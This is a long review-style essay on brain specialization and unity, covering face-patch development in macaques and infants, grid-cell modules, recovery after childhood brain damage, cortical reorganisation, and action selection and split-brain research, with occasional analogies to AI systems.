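Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether a brain region for faces develops in monkeys that have not seen faces. They raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks, and kept other monkeys out of sight. These three had toys, regular play and plenty of other things to look at. Four control monkeys grew up seeing faces.

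By 200 days of age, the controls had robust face patches, which are small areas that respond more to faces than to objects. The deprived monkeys' face responses were weak and inconsistent, or not significant. But their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places. The deprived monkeys had an average of 311 voxels that responded selectively to hands, compared with 202 in the controls, so their visual systems were not generally less responsive.

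Arcaro and colleagues explain the usual location of face patches without assuming an inborn preference for faces. Macaques are born with a map of the visual field across their visual cortex, with neighboring areas responding to neighboring places in view. An infant learns that faces are important and looks straight at them, which sends information about faces to the part of the map for the center of gaze. Scenes extend to the edges of view, so scene patches form elsewhere on the map. The control monkeys did look more at faces than at hands, even before they had face patches, whereas the face-deprived monkeys looked more at hands.

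A nativist can reply that the deprived monkeys were born with a face region that deteriorated from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues consider this version of nativism almost impossible to refute. That is slightly overstated, because a region in newborns that responded selectively to faces would be good evidence for the nativist view. In one-month-old macaques, however, the future face areas respond as strongly to objects as to faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, even after the deprived monkeys were allowed to see faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of normally reared animals, which might mean that the experience has to come early.

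It is less certain that monkeys have to learn to look at faces. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and treats this as evidence of an innate response. Arcaro and colleagues argue that the deprived macaques' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant. But they first showed faces to their own deprived monkeys at 90 days, so they could have missed an early preference that had faded.

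Artificial networks allow a cleaner version of the same experiment. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training images of a network that learned to classify objects. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though less specifically than usual, and it could still tell faces apart. Features it had learned for other objects were apparently useful for faces too. Part of a network can therefore respond selectively to something it was never trained on, though the macaque results suggest that monkeys may not work the same way.

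### Specialized responses in infants

Human infants acquire some specialized responses within months. *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports brain scans of infants watching videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The researchers recruited 87 infants and obtained usable scans from 52. Their main results come from 26 infants, aged two to nine months, whom they scanned with a new head coil that gave clearer signals.

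In the 19 infants with enough data, Kosakowski and colleagues used some scans to find the voxels with the strongest preference for a category, and other scans to measure how those voxels responded. They found selective responses to faces, scenes and bodies in the regions that specialize in them in adults. An earlier team had found preferences for faces and scenes but not full selectivity. Kosakowski and colleagues did not find selectivity either when they analyzed scans from an older coil like the one that team had used, so weaker data probably explain the earlier result.

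They also tested the idea that face regions begin by responding to simple features, such as curves and coarse detail. The object videos contained more of both than the face videos, but the infants' face region responded more to faces. The evidence for scenes was less clear, because the scene region responded about as much to abstract swirling colors as to scenes.

These results average over infants of quite different ages, so they do not show exactly when the responses begin. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which used electrodes on the scalp, found face responses only after four months of age.

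In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 two-month-olds and analyzed the scans of 101, along with scans of 44 infants at nine months. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. The researchers tested whether pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of activity, rather than looking for a region devoted to each category.

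In high-level visual cortex, they did so even at two months, after adjustment for color, size and two measures of shape. The patterns also distinguished animate from inanimate things, and the correlation between this distinction and brain activity rose with age, from about 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Early visual cortex changed differently. Its activity reflected both simple and complex features at two months, but mostly simple ones in older groups. Interactive specialization predicts this kind of narrowing.

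In *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether infants need to find their own way around before they develop brain regions for processing scenes. They combined new scans with some from the 2022 study, for a total of 32 infants. All three scene regions known from adults responded more to scenes than to other videos, even in the 22 infants who had probably not started crawling.

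The scene regions also responded selectively in the younger half of the sample, whose average age was 3.7 months. Using text-message surveys of 222 parents, Kamps and colleagues estimated that infants of about that age have spent 286 waking hours in motion, nearly all of it while someone carried or pushed them. Infants therefore don't need to crawl for these responses to appear, but they might still need passive experience of motion.

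The infant studies count against any version of gradual modularization in which specialized regions take years to appear, but they do not show that the regions are innate. A two-month-old has already seen a great deal, and a learning process that starts with helpful biases might need only a few weeks to produce such regions. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories or can distinguish them to some extent from birth.

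### Connections that come before the specialty

A region's existing connections may explain why a specialty usually appears in the same place. In *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, Saygin, Osher, Norton and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. They measured brain activity and the bundles of fibers that link distant parts of the brain. The word area developed between the two scans, and a child's connections at five predicted where it would be at eight. Reading could not have created those earlier connections, although other experience might have.

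Connections could also help explain some responses that develop without sight. Kosakowski and colleagues note that in people blind from birth, the usual face region responds selectively when they hear or touch face-related stimuli. Looking at faces cannot have caused these responses. Kosakowski and colleagues suggest that early connections to frontal and parietal regions, as well as visual ones, influence where specializations develop.

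Both findings fit interactive specialization well, because in Johnson's theory a region's function depends partly on the regions it connects to. They also fit a moderate nativism in which genes determine many of the long-range connections. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how specific the starting biases are.

### How smooth gradients can produce sharp boundaries

A 2025 paper in *Nature* by Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete shows how gradual differences between cells could give some parts of the brain sharp borders. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes the theory, called peak selection, in which a smooth gradient combines with local competition to create separate modules.

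They tested it on a model of grid cells, neurons that help animals track their position. As a rat crosses a room, each grid cell fires at points that form a regular triangular pattern. Cells with similar spacing between these points form a module, and the spacing jumps from one module to the next. This use of "module" differs from any of Fodor's or Carruthers's.

A gradient is not enough to produce the jumps. In simulations described in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018), separate networks with gradually changing properties produced gradually changing spacings. Khona and colleagues get jumps by using two kinds of interaction between nearby cells:

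1. The reach of one interaction changes gradually along the tissue, so the spacing it favors also changes gradually.
2. The other has the same reach everywhere. It favors a few particular spacings over those in between, much as a guitar string of fixed length can sound some notes but not others.
3. Small random differences in activity grow into regular patterns. At each place, the pattern with the most combined support grows fastest and suppresses the rest.
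4. Farther along the tissue, the gradient shifts its support toward a different spacing. The same pattern keeps winning until another favored one overtakes it, and then the spacing jumps.

To show the effect with a simplified calculation, let *k* be the number of firing points per meter, and suppose the fixed interaction allows only *k* = 1, 2 or 3. The gradient favors a value *p* that falls smoothly along the tissue. Each pattern has the score −(*k* − *p*)², and the pattern with the highest score forms.

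| *p* | Score for *k* = 3 | Score for *k* = 2 | Score for *k* = 1 | Winning spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −3.24 | 1/3 meter |
| 2.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −2.56 | 1/3 meter |
| 2.4 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −1.96 | 1/2 meter |
| 1.6 | −1.96 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 1/2 meter |
| 1.4 | −2.56 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 1 meter |

The cells change considerably between *p* = 2.4 and *p* = 1.6, but the spacing stays the same. A much smaller change in *p*, from 2.6 to 2.4, moves the tissue into another module.

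If the theory is right, biologists may find no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where one module meets the next. The theory also predicts that the spacings of neighboring modules will have simple ratios and that the number of modules will stay the same if the whole system grows. In an abstract for a 2021 talk, Chandra wrote that the model explained existing grid cell data better than earlier models.

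Recent recordings suggest that these modules do not depend on visual experience. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites work by Guardamagna and colleagues, who found up to three modules in ten-day-old rat pups that had not opened their eyes or explored. This is consistent with the modules organizing themselves, but a detailed genetic program could also produce them this early. It is also unknown whether peak selection explains the borders of areas for faces or language.

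### Specialized for what, and for whom?

Each grid module has a sharp border and a distinct scale, but its output is useful mainly in combination with that of other modules. An animal cannot work out where it is from a single module, because the module's pattern repeats. Suppose three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps along a straight track. With all three, the animal can distinguish 60 positions, because 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. Without the 5-step module, it can distinguish only 12, so it cannot tell step 5 from step 17.

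A face region may depend on other regions in a similar way. It develops alongside the regions that send it information and the regions that use its output. That output only has to be useful to those regions, so it doesn't need a format that an outsider could read or a different system could use. By contrast, developers design an AI service's interface so that other systems can use it.

A learned specialty also does not give a region a goal of its own. The hand patches in the face-deprived monkeys developed from what the animals saw and paid attention to. They may have helped the monkeys recognize hands, but nothing suggests the patches had aims separate from the animals' own.

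Some definitions of modularity blur the distinction between specialization and autonomy. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes typical modules as specialized, sparsely interacting and largely able to work without one another. Developmental evidence supports the specialization of many cortical regions much better than it supports their autonomy.

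Learned systems can also have separable parts if developers train for them, as Wang and colleagues did with their mixture of experts. But there is no evidence that brain development involves comparable pressure for a face region to work outside the brain it grew in.

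## What happens to a function when its brain region is lost

Adults with brain damage often lose abilities for good, as G.S. lost much of his grammar. But some people who lost the same part of the brain around birth grow up to understand complicated sentences, so other tissue can sometimes do a lost region's job. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to remove an ability from an AI system by deleting the part that seems to provide it.

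### Four kinds of recovery

Researchers use the word "reorganization" for at least four processes:

- Another region takes over a job that it could not do before.
- Surviving tissue that already did part of the job does more of it.
- Connections that were always present, but too weak to notice, start to have an effect. Researchers call this unmasking.
- The person practices more or does the task in a different way.

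*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that there is no good evidence that cortical reorganisation happens naturally. Under the paper's definition, a brain region has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, it performs a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain, and the person's behavior depends on the result.

Their review has clear examples of the other three. Two monkeys lost the whole hand area of the primary motor cortex, which controls movement, but regained much of their hand use in about four months. When researchers later switched off the surviving motor cortex with a drug, the monkeys could still use their hands. The deficit came back only when the researchers drugged the neighboring premotor regions, which had represented the hand even before the injury.

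A rapid change in what a brain region responds to is often a sign of unmasking. When researchers cut the nerve that serves much of a monkey's palm, the part of the cortex that had responded to the palm began to respond to the back of the hand. Most of this change was visible the same day, which is too soon for new long-distance connections to have grown.

Blind people are better on average than sighted people at feeling fine ridges with a fingertip, and practice may explain why. In one experiment, sighted people caught up within four days of training.

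### Language after a stroke at birth

Some of the most impressive recoveries follow strokes in newborns. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a large left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth with 12 of their healthy siblings.

In the scanner, the participants judged spoken sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant". In the control task, they listened for a beep after the same sentences played backward. All the siblings processed the sentences mainly in the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants processed them mainly in the right, in areas that mirror the usual language regions. The exception had one of the two smallest lesions.

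The stroke participants were about as good at language as their siblings, even with difficult sentences that had one clause inside another. The groups differed significantly on only one of four tests, which was so easy that the averages were 98% and 99.7%. But the stroke participants had mild impairments outside language, including slower processing and slightly weaker short-term memory.

The right-hemisphere areas involved usually help people recognize emotion in a voice, and they still did so in the stroke participants, who identified vocal emotions about as accurately as their siblings. The two functions occupied largely separate patches of the right hemisphere.

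The frontal and temporal parts of the language network also nearly always developed together on the right, even though some participants had enough healthy tissue on the left to have kept part of the network there. Seydell-Greenwald, Vladyko and colleagues found in *Right-lateralization of the visual word form area after left-hemisphere perinatal stroke* that the region for written words had moved to the right too, as one would expect if a region's connections help determine its specialty.

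Newport and colleagues chose participants with few other medical problems, so these participants probably had better outcomes than most. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, children who had strokes around birth often score significantly lower than healthy children on standardized language tests, largely because many of them have epilepsy.

Makin and Krakauer do not count even this as a takeover, because the right hemisphere of a healthy adult also responds to sentences, though less strongly, and some healthy people process language mainly on the right. Newport and colleagues call the change reorganization, but their explanation is similar. They think young children use both hemispheres to process sentences, so a child who loses the left regions can build on what the right ones already do. Both accounts imply that language cannot move to just any part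 of the brain.

Saying that language "moved" is also a little misleading, because a newborn has no grammar to lose. These cases show that language can develop without its usual regions, but not that a mature ability can move after its region is gone.

### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing or disconnecting an entire hemisphere. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had this operation when they were between three months and 11 years old. They scored from 91 to 118 on verbal comprehension, where 100 is average. They scored lower, from 72 to 95, on perceptual organization, which covers tasks such as working with visual patterns. The operation also commonly causes weakness on one side of the body and blindness in half of the visual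 field.

The verbal scores are less surprising than they look. Four of the six patients had lost the right hemisphere, so their usual language regions were intact. The other two had lost the left, but both had strokes around birth, so their language may have developed in the right hemisphere years before the surgery.

Kliemann and colleagues scanned all six people at rest to see which brain regions' activity rose and fell together. Within each of seven standard networks, these links were about as strong as in healthy people. Links between different networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six people they were stronger than in 95% of a healthy comparison group of 1,482. Kliemann and colleagues suggest this extra communication may be part of how the brain reorganizes.

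Later work makes that interpretation less certain. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that the default-mode network stays active even in a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected and left in place. An earlier conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, reported stronger links between networks in the disconnected hemisphere than in the working one. Since a disconnected hemisphere can do little for the person, neither normal networks nor strong links between them are good evidence of recovery.

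Behavioral tests are more informative. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain*, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 people, with a median age of 16.7, who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. Participants briefly saw two faces, or two words such as "soap" and "soup", and said whether they were the same. Adults usually depend more on the left hemisphere for words and the right for faces, but participants did about equally well on both tasks whichever hemisphere they still had, with average accuracy above 80%.

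They were still significantly less accurate than people with two hemispheres, though by less than 10 percentage points. Granovetter and colleagues suggest that words and faces may compete for space when both must fit into one hemisphere. If so, the remaining hemisphere can do both jobs, but each less accurately.

### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

The visual cortex of people born blind is a better test of whether one region can take over another's function, because it does not mirror any language region. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011) found that the left visual cortex of these adults is more active when they understand sentences than when they do harder tasks with degraded language, so difficulty cannot explain the response. The activity also varied with the sounds of words, their meanings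 and the structure of sentences. Bedny and colleagues concluded that regions that evolved for vision can take on language as a result of early experience.

*A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) compared people born blind with people who lost their sight later. Left visual areas responded more to sentences than to backward speech only in those born blind.

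It is less clear whether blind people need activity in the visual cortex to understand language. Magnetic stimulation at the back of the head doubled their errors in reading Braille in one study, and in another it made them produce verbs with the wrong meaning. But Makin and Krakauer point out that the effects of repeated stimulation spread beyond the target. They also find it suspicious that stimulating the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the touch area for the reading hand. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that early visual areas in blind people responded to spoken words but carried little detailed information about their meanings.

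The activity in blind people's visual cortex may also be partly a response to sound. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind synchronize* reports that activity in the early visual cortex follows the rhythm of intelligible speech, perhaps through pathways that already link hearing and vision in sighted people. If so, the change would be closer to the unmasking of an existing connection than to a takeover of the region by a new function.

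Children born with dense cataracts provide indirect evidence that the visual cortex keeps its original abilities. Some who had surgery as late as age 12 could immediately see a little and were susceptible to visual illusions. If language had fully replaced vision in the visual cortex, they would probably have seen much less. However, some may have had a little sight before surgery.

Experiments on deaf cats show more directly that a region can help with a different sense. Researchers cooled an area of the auditory cortex that cats normally use to locate sounds, which temporarily switched it off. In three cats deafened at eight days old, this nearly eliminated the ability to locate things by sight on the side opposite the cooled area, but it had no such effect in hearing cats. The deaf cats depended on the area for a visual task, though its function was still to locate things. Cooling a visual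 area instead made both groups fail, so the auditory area could not replace ordinary visual processing.

The rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes, come closest to meeting Makin and Krakauer's conditions. Destroying that cortex eliminated the animals' responses to the light. Makin and Krakauer reply that the animals only had to detect the light, so the area's usual computation may have been enough. The objection is reasonable but sets a high standard, since any successful change of function could turn out to rely on an older, more general ability.

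### The hand area after amputation

The body's map in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was long the standard example of takeover in adults. Neighboring body parts are mostly neighbors on the map. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* reports that in monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, signals from the face "invaded" the arm's entire territory, a distance of 10 to 14 millimeters.

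Makin and Krakauer argue that the usual way of mapping the cortex can make it look as if one body part has taken over another's area. Researchers label each patch of cortex with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to the index finger with a strength of 10, to the middle finger with 6 and to the thumb with 3. Researchers will label it "index finger". If that finger is lost, they can test only the others and will label the patch "middle finger", even though its response to the middle finger is still 6.

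When researchers numbed people's index fingers, the brain areas for the neighboring fingers seemed to expand into the index finger's area. But the same expansion appeared in scans taken before the numbing if the researchers left the index finger out of the analysis.

This explanation does not fully account for the monkeys, because their hand area did become more responsive to the face. But the new signals seem to come from the brainstem. The response stopped when researchers switched off the brainstem relay for the hand, but not when they switched off the cortical face area. The cortex may therefore have received face signals through its old hand pathway without any major rewiring of its own.

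Earlier human studies mostly compared amputees with non-amputees. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) instead followed three adults who were about to lose an arm. The researchers scanned each adult twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. They scanned one again after a year and a half and another after five years. For comparison, they also scanned sixteen people with both arms over the first six months.

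All three participants could still feel the missing hand and try to move its fingers. Schone and colleagues trained a program on brain activity from before the amputation to recognize which finger a person was moving, then tested it on attempts to move the missing fingers. At the final scans, the program identified the correct finger about 90% of the time for two participants and 67% for the third, who already had limited control of the hand before surgery. All three results were well above chance. The lip area had not spread into the hand area, and scans of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier looked similar.

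The activity for different fingers became slightly less distinct in certain comparisons, and three people are too few to rule out larger changes in other people. But in these three, the cortex clearly kept a detailed map of the missing hand.

Some researchers dispute that takeover is a myth. They think a region could keep its old map and also respond to something new. Schone and colleagues found no such response to the lips, though they acknowledge that other work has found remapping in child amputees. *Pandora's Box*, a short comment on their study, asks whether the map would persist in someone who did not feel a phantom limb. Makin and Krakauer cite evidence that it does in the few amputees who feel none.

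Clinical researchers also report brain changes in adults that seem to matter. *Beyond motor recovery*, a 2026 review of facial paralysis, notes that changes in the motor cortex correlate with the severity of patients' involuntary movements, though the correlation does not show which causes which. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* describes paralyzed patients whose surgeons moved the tendon of an elbow muscle so that the muscle could close the hand. As the patients learned to grip with it, the muscle's place on the motor map shifted toward the hand area. Makin and Krakauer would have to explain this kind of change, but the study had very few patients.

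### Damage to an adult brain

The dispute over takeover has little bearing on the practical difference between children and adults. About 30% of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, and *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that fewer than 24% of them recover fully within 18 months. Most of their recovery depends on surviving tissue near the damage in the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere sometimes becomes more active, but it rarely restores the lost abilities.

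Newport and colleagues suggest that the right hemisphere loses its ability to take over language as language becomes concentrated on the left, perhaps within the first few years of life. But *Structural networking of the developing brain* cites evidence that children who had strokes at younger ages tended to have weaker cognitive abilities overall, although the relationship was not simple. A young brain may have more ways to adapt, but it also has to develop its other abilities with less tissue.

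Adults occasionally do well after losing much of their brain function. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who was high-functioning six years after a stroke and surgery left him with little more than one working hemisphere. Some impairment is more typical. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* examined 64 patients with damage to the visual regions that recognize words, objects and faces. Damage to one side impaired performance, but less than damage to both, because both hemispheres contribute to recognition.

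The childhood cases show that an ability can persist without the brain region that usually supports it, most clearly when the rest of the system can still learn. An engineer who deletes part of an AI model should therefore test whether the ability is gone, and test again after any further training. A stricter test, suggested by the monkeys that recovered the use of their hands, is to also disable the parts most likely to compensate.

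The lasting deficits in adults show that brain regions are not freely interchangeable. A developer can replace one translation service with another that accepts the same input and returns the same kind of output. G.S. still had a right hemisphere with some capacity for language, but it could not simply replace the left. In the people who had strokes at birth, the right hemisphere had years to develop that capacity and the connections that let the rest of the brain use it.

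## What makes many specialized parts one agent

A person has separate brain regions for faces and for language, and a network that coordinates work on hard problems, yet usually does one thing at a time for reasonably consistent reasons. "Unity" can mean at least three things here:

- Shared information: what one part detects is available to the other parts.
- Consistent preferences: the system's choices all fit one ranking of the options.
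- One stream of action: the parts do not try to carry out incompatible actions at the same time.

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when its members share all their information and each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three friends are planning a vacation and share everything they know. Ruth prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to the city. Tom's order is mountains, city, sea, and Eve's is city, sea, mountains. If they vote on each pair, the sea beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city, and the city beats the sea.

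Consistent preferences, shared information and a single stream of action are different kinds of unity, and a system can have some without the others. A couple who both want bread and milk but can't reach each other have consistent preferences without shared information, so each may buy both. A car whose two drivers swap seats every hour has a single stream of action. If the drivers never speak and want to reach different cities, they have neither shared information nor consistent preferences, and the car may go back and forth all day.

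A unified agent needs one stream of action and fairly consistent preferences. Its parts need to share information only when one part's best action depends on what another has detected.

### Choosing one action

An animal cannot walk toward food and away from a predator at once, so something has to determine which of its systems controls its legs. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this the selection problem. They propose that vertebrates solve much of it with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The process would work roughly like this:

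1. Each system that could use the body signals how urgent its action is. For feeding, this depends on whether food is in view and how much energy the animal has left.
2. The basal ganglia compare these signals on a common scale. Inheritance and learning set the weights, so even a faint sign of a predator can outweigh strong hunger.
3. At rest, the output cells of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the centers that produce movements.
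4. When an action wins, the output cells that inhibit its movement center fall silent, which releases the action. The other centers stay inhibited.

*The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes the circuits behind the last two steps and reports that their basic organization is similar in all vertebrates.

The competing systems could instead inhibit one another directly, but that would take many more connections. If each of *n* systems inhibits every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central selector they need only 2*n*, because each system has one connection to the selector and one from it. Ten systems would need 90 connections without a selector and 20 with one. A separate selector also makes it easier to change one behavior without disturbing how the animal switches between behaviors. The selector is itself a specialized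 part, so specialization helps to produce unity here.

Picking the most urgent action can still go wrong. Suppose an animal's hunger is 6.0 and its thirst is 5.9. A few bites reduce its hunger to 5.8, so it walks to the water, and after a few sips it goes back to the food. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. The remedy is to give extra support to whatever the animal is already doing. If eating got a bonus of 1, the animal would keep eating until its hunger fell below 4.9.

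Redgrave and colleagues do not think the basal ganglia do all the selecting. People can walk and chew gum at the same time, so the brain must make several selections at once, and some higher level has to rule out bad combinations, such as walking forward while looking backward. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* points out that the output cells are far fewer than the cells they influence, and that simply lifting inhibition conveys little information. It proposes a more complex code for the output, but does not dispute that the basal ganglia influence action.

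### Comparing unlike options

A selector can compare hunger with fear only if both are measured on one scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that a single scale of value is mathematically necessary for consistent choices. Such a scale also prevents circular preferences. If every option has one number and the highest always wins, a system that prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to the city must also prefer the sea to the city.

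The brain may have something like this scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in this area and a few others reflects how much people value things as different as money, smells and attractive faces. In one experiment, activity in part of this area tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

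Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could predict how much people valued the lotteries they heard, and vice versa. Jackson and colleagues' program failed at this kind of transfer when identifying task rules from activity in the multiple-demand network. The brain may therefore represent value more abstractly than it represents rules.

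*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether people have a common currency of value. Even if one brain region responds to many kinds of reward, a person may still be unable to rank every pair of options. For example, someone may have no settled preference between a career in law and one in music. But an agent can leave some pairs unranked and still choose consistently among the rest.

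### Making information available to every part

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain shares information through a "global workspace". In his theory, many specialized processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to the workspace, which holds very little at a time. The brain then broadcasts whatever gets in to all the other processes, which can use it for speech, memory or action. The workspace's limited capacity distinguishes it from the common pool in Barrett's enzyme model.

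Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version of the theory in which cells with long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex, do the broadcasting. When information enters the workspace, activity in these cells rises suddenly. The researchers call this sudden rise ignition.

The Cogitate Consortium tested this theory against a rival, integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex both when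 a picture appeared and when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of.

Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, even when the difference did not matter for the task. But of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of epilepsy patients, 123 responded when a picture appeared, and none showed the predicted pattern of responses at both moments. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which face or object people were looking at, and little about which way it was turned. The rival theory's prediction of sustained synchronization in the back of the brain also failed. The consortium declined to declare a winner, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation.

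These results are stronger evidence against the proposed location of the workspace than against the idea of broadcasting. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could keep the workspace and place it elsewhere. They also say the prefrontal cortex might broadcast only some kinds of content, such as categories. That could still be enough to coordinate many actions. For a person to step out of a cyclist's way, their walking system has to receive the information that a cyclist is coming, but not which way the cyclist's head is turned.

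### Three specialists without a planner

Selection, a common scale and broadcasting can together produce behavior that looks planned. In an invented example, three specialists receive the same description of a camp and compete to control a camper's body. Each bids a number from 0 to 10, and the highest bidder takes control.

| State of the camp | Wood gatherer | Fire lighter | Cook | Resulting action |
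|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wood, no fire | 8 | 1 | 2 | Gather wood |
| Wood, no fire | 4 | 7 | 2 | Light the fire |
| Wood and fire | 4 | 0 | 9 | Cook dinner |

The camper gathers wood, lights a fire and cooks, but no part contains this sequence. The fire lighter's bids depend only on wood and flames, and the cook's depend only on whether there is a fire. The order arises because each action changes the camp, which changes the next bids.

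The camper needs all three mechanisms to cook dinner. If the cook stops receiving the description and always acts as if there is a fire, it bids 9 at the start and the camper puts a pan on the cold ground. If the wood gatherer bids on a scale of 0 to 100, its bids become 80, 40 and 40, and the camper gathers wood all night. Without selection, the wood gatherer and the cook both act once the fire is lit, so the camper walks into the forest with the pan.

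The arrangement works only because someone chose rules that fit together. In a brain, those rules would have to come from evolution and learning. The arrangement also responds only to the present state of the camp, so if dinner required ingredients that the camper should have bought last week, none of the three specialists would have bought them.

### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

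Surgeons occasionally treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibers that joins the two hemispheres. The operation stops most direct exchange of information between the hemispheres, so it is a good test of which kinds of unity depend on that exchange.

Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In the classic experiments, which Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, researchers used this arrangement to give information to one hemisphere at a time. In an example from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand. Neither response shows the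 combined idea, a hot dog.

Preferences can also differ between the hemispheres. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could not produce speech but could answer questions by arranging letter tiles. When the researchers showed the word "job" only to his right hemisphere and asked what he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He also rated 16 words from good to bad, and his ratings were consistently more negative when his right hemisphere saw the word.

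About a month later, P.S. gave 12 of 16 words the same rating whichever hemisphere saw them. LeDoux and colleagues found this agreement unsurprising, because the two hemispheres had shared a lifetime of experiences. They report that he was calm on the day the ratings agreed and hard to manage on the day they differed. He was an unusual patient, and the two tests used different scales and partly different words. Still, his case suggests that one body can contain two systems of preferences, and that shared experience can keep them roughly aligned.

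Action is harder to split. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on both sides of the debate, that patients generally behave normally and report feeling unchanged. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes exceptions, such as patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie reported in 1985 that some patients regularly took an hour or two to get dressed, according to TheCollector's popular article *Split-Brain*.

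### One agent or two?

Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged part of the classic account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two split-brain patients and confirmed that neither could compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But wherever something appeared in the visual field, the patients could report that it was there, where it was and often what it was. They answered about equally well with either hand or by speaking. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

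de Haan and colleagues list three other ways in which the responses could stay unified. Information may cross through connections deeper in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. And the hemispheres may exchange cues through behavior. In one experiment, researchers flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. That looks like two agents playing a guessing game, although he may have known the answer and found it hard to say. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two.

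Tests of newer patients support the classic account. Bekir and colleagues tested three people with a completely severed corpus callosum. A researcher touched the fingers of one of them, T.J., while she was blindfolded. She located the touch correctly in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but when she had to show the matching place on the other hand, she was correct in only 4 of 30, fewer than the 7 or so expected from guessing. Some patients in this group also did a version of the 2017 task and showed no sign of unified control, according to a talk by Michael Miller at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026).

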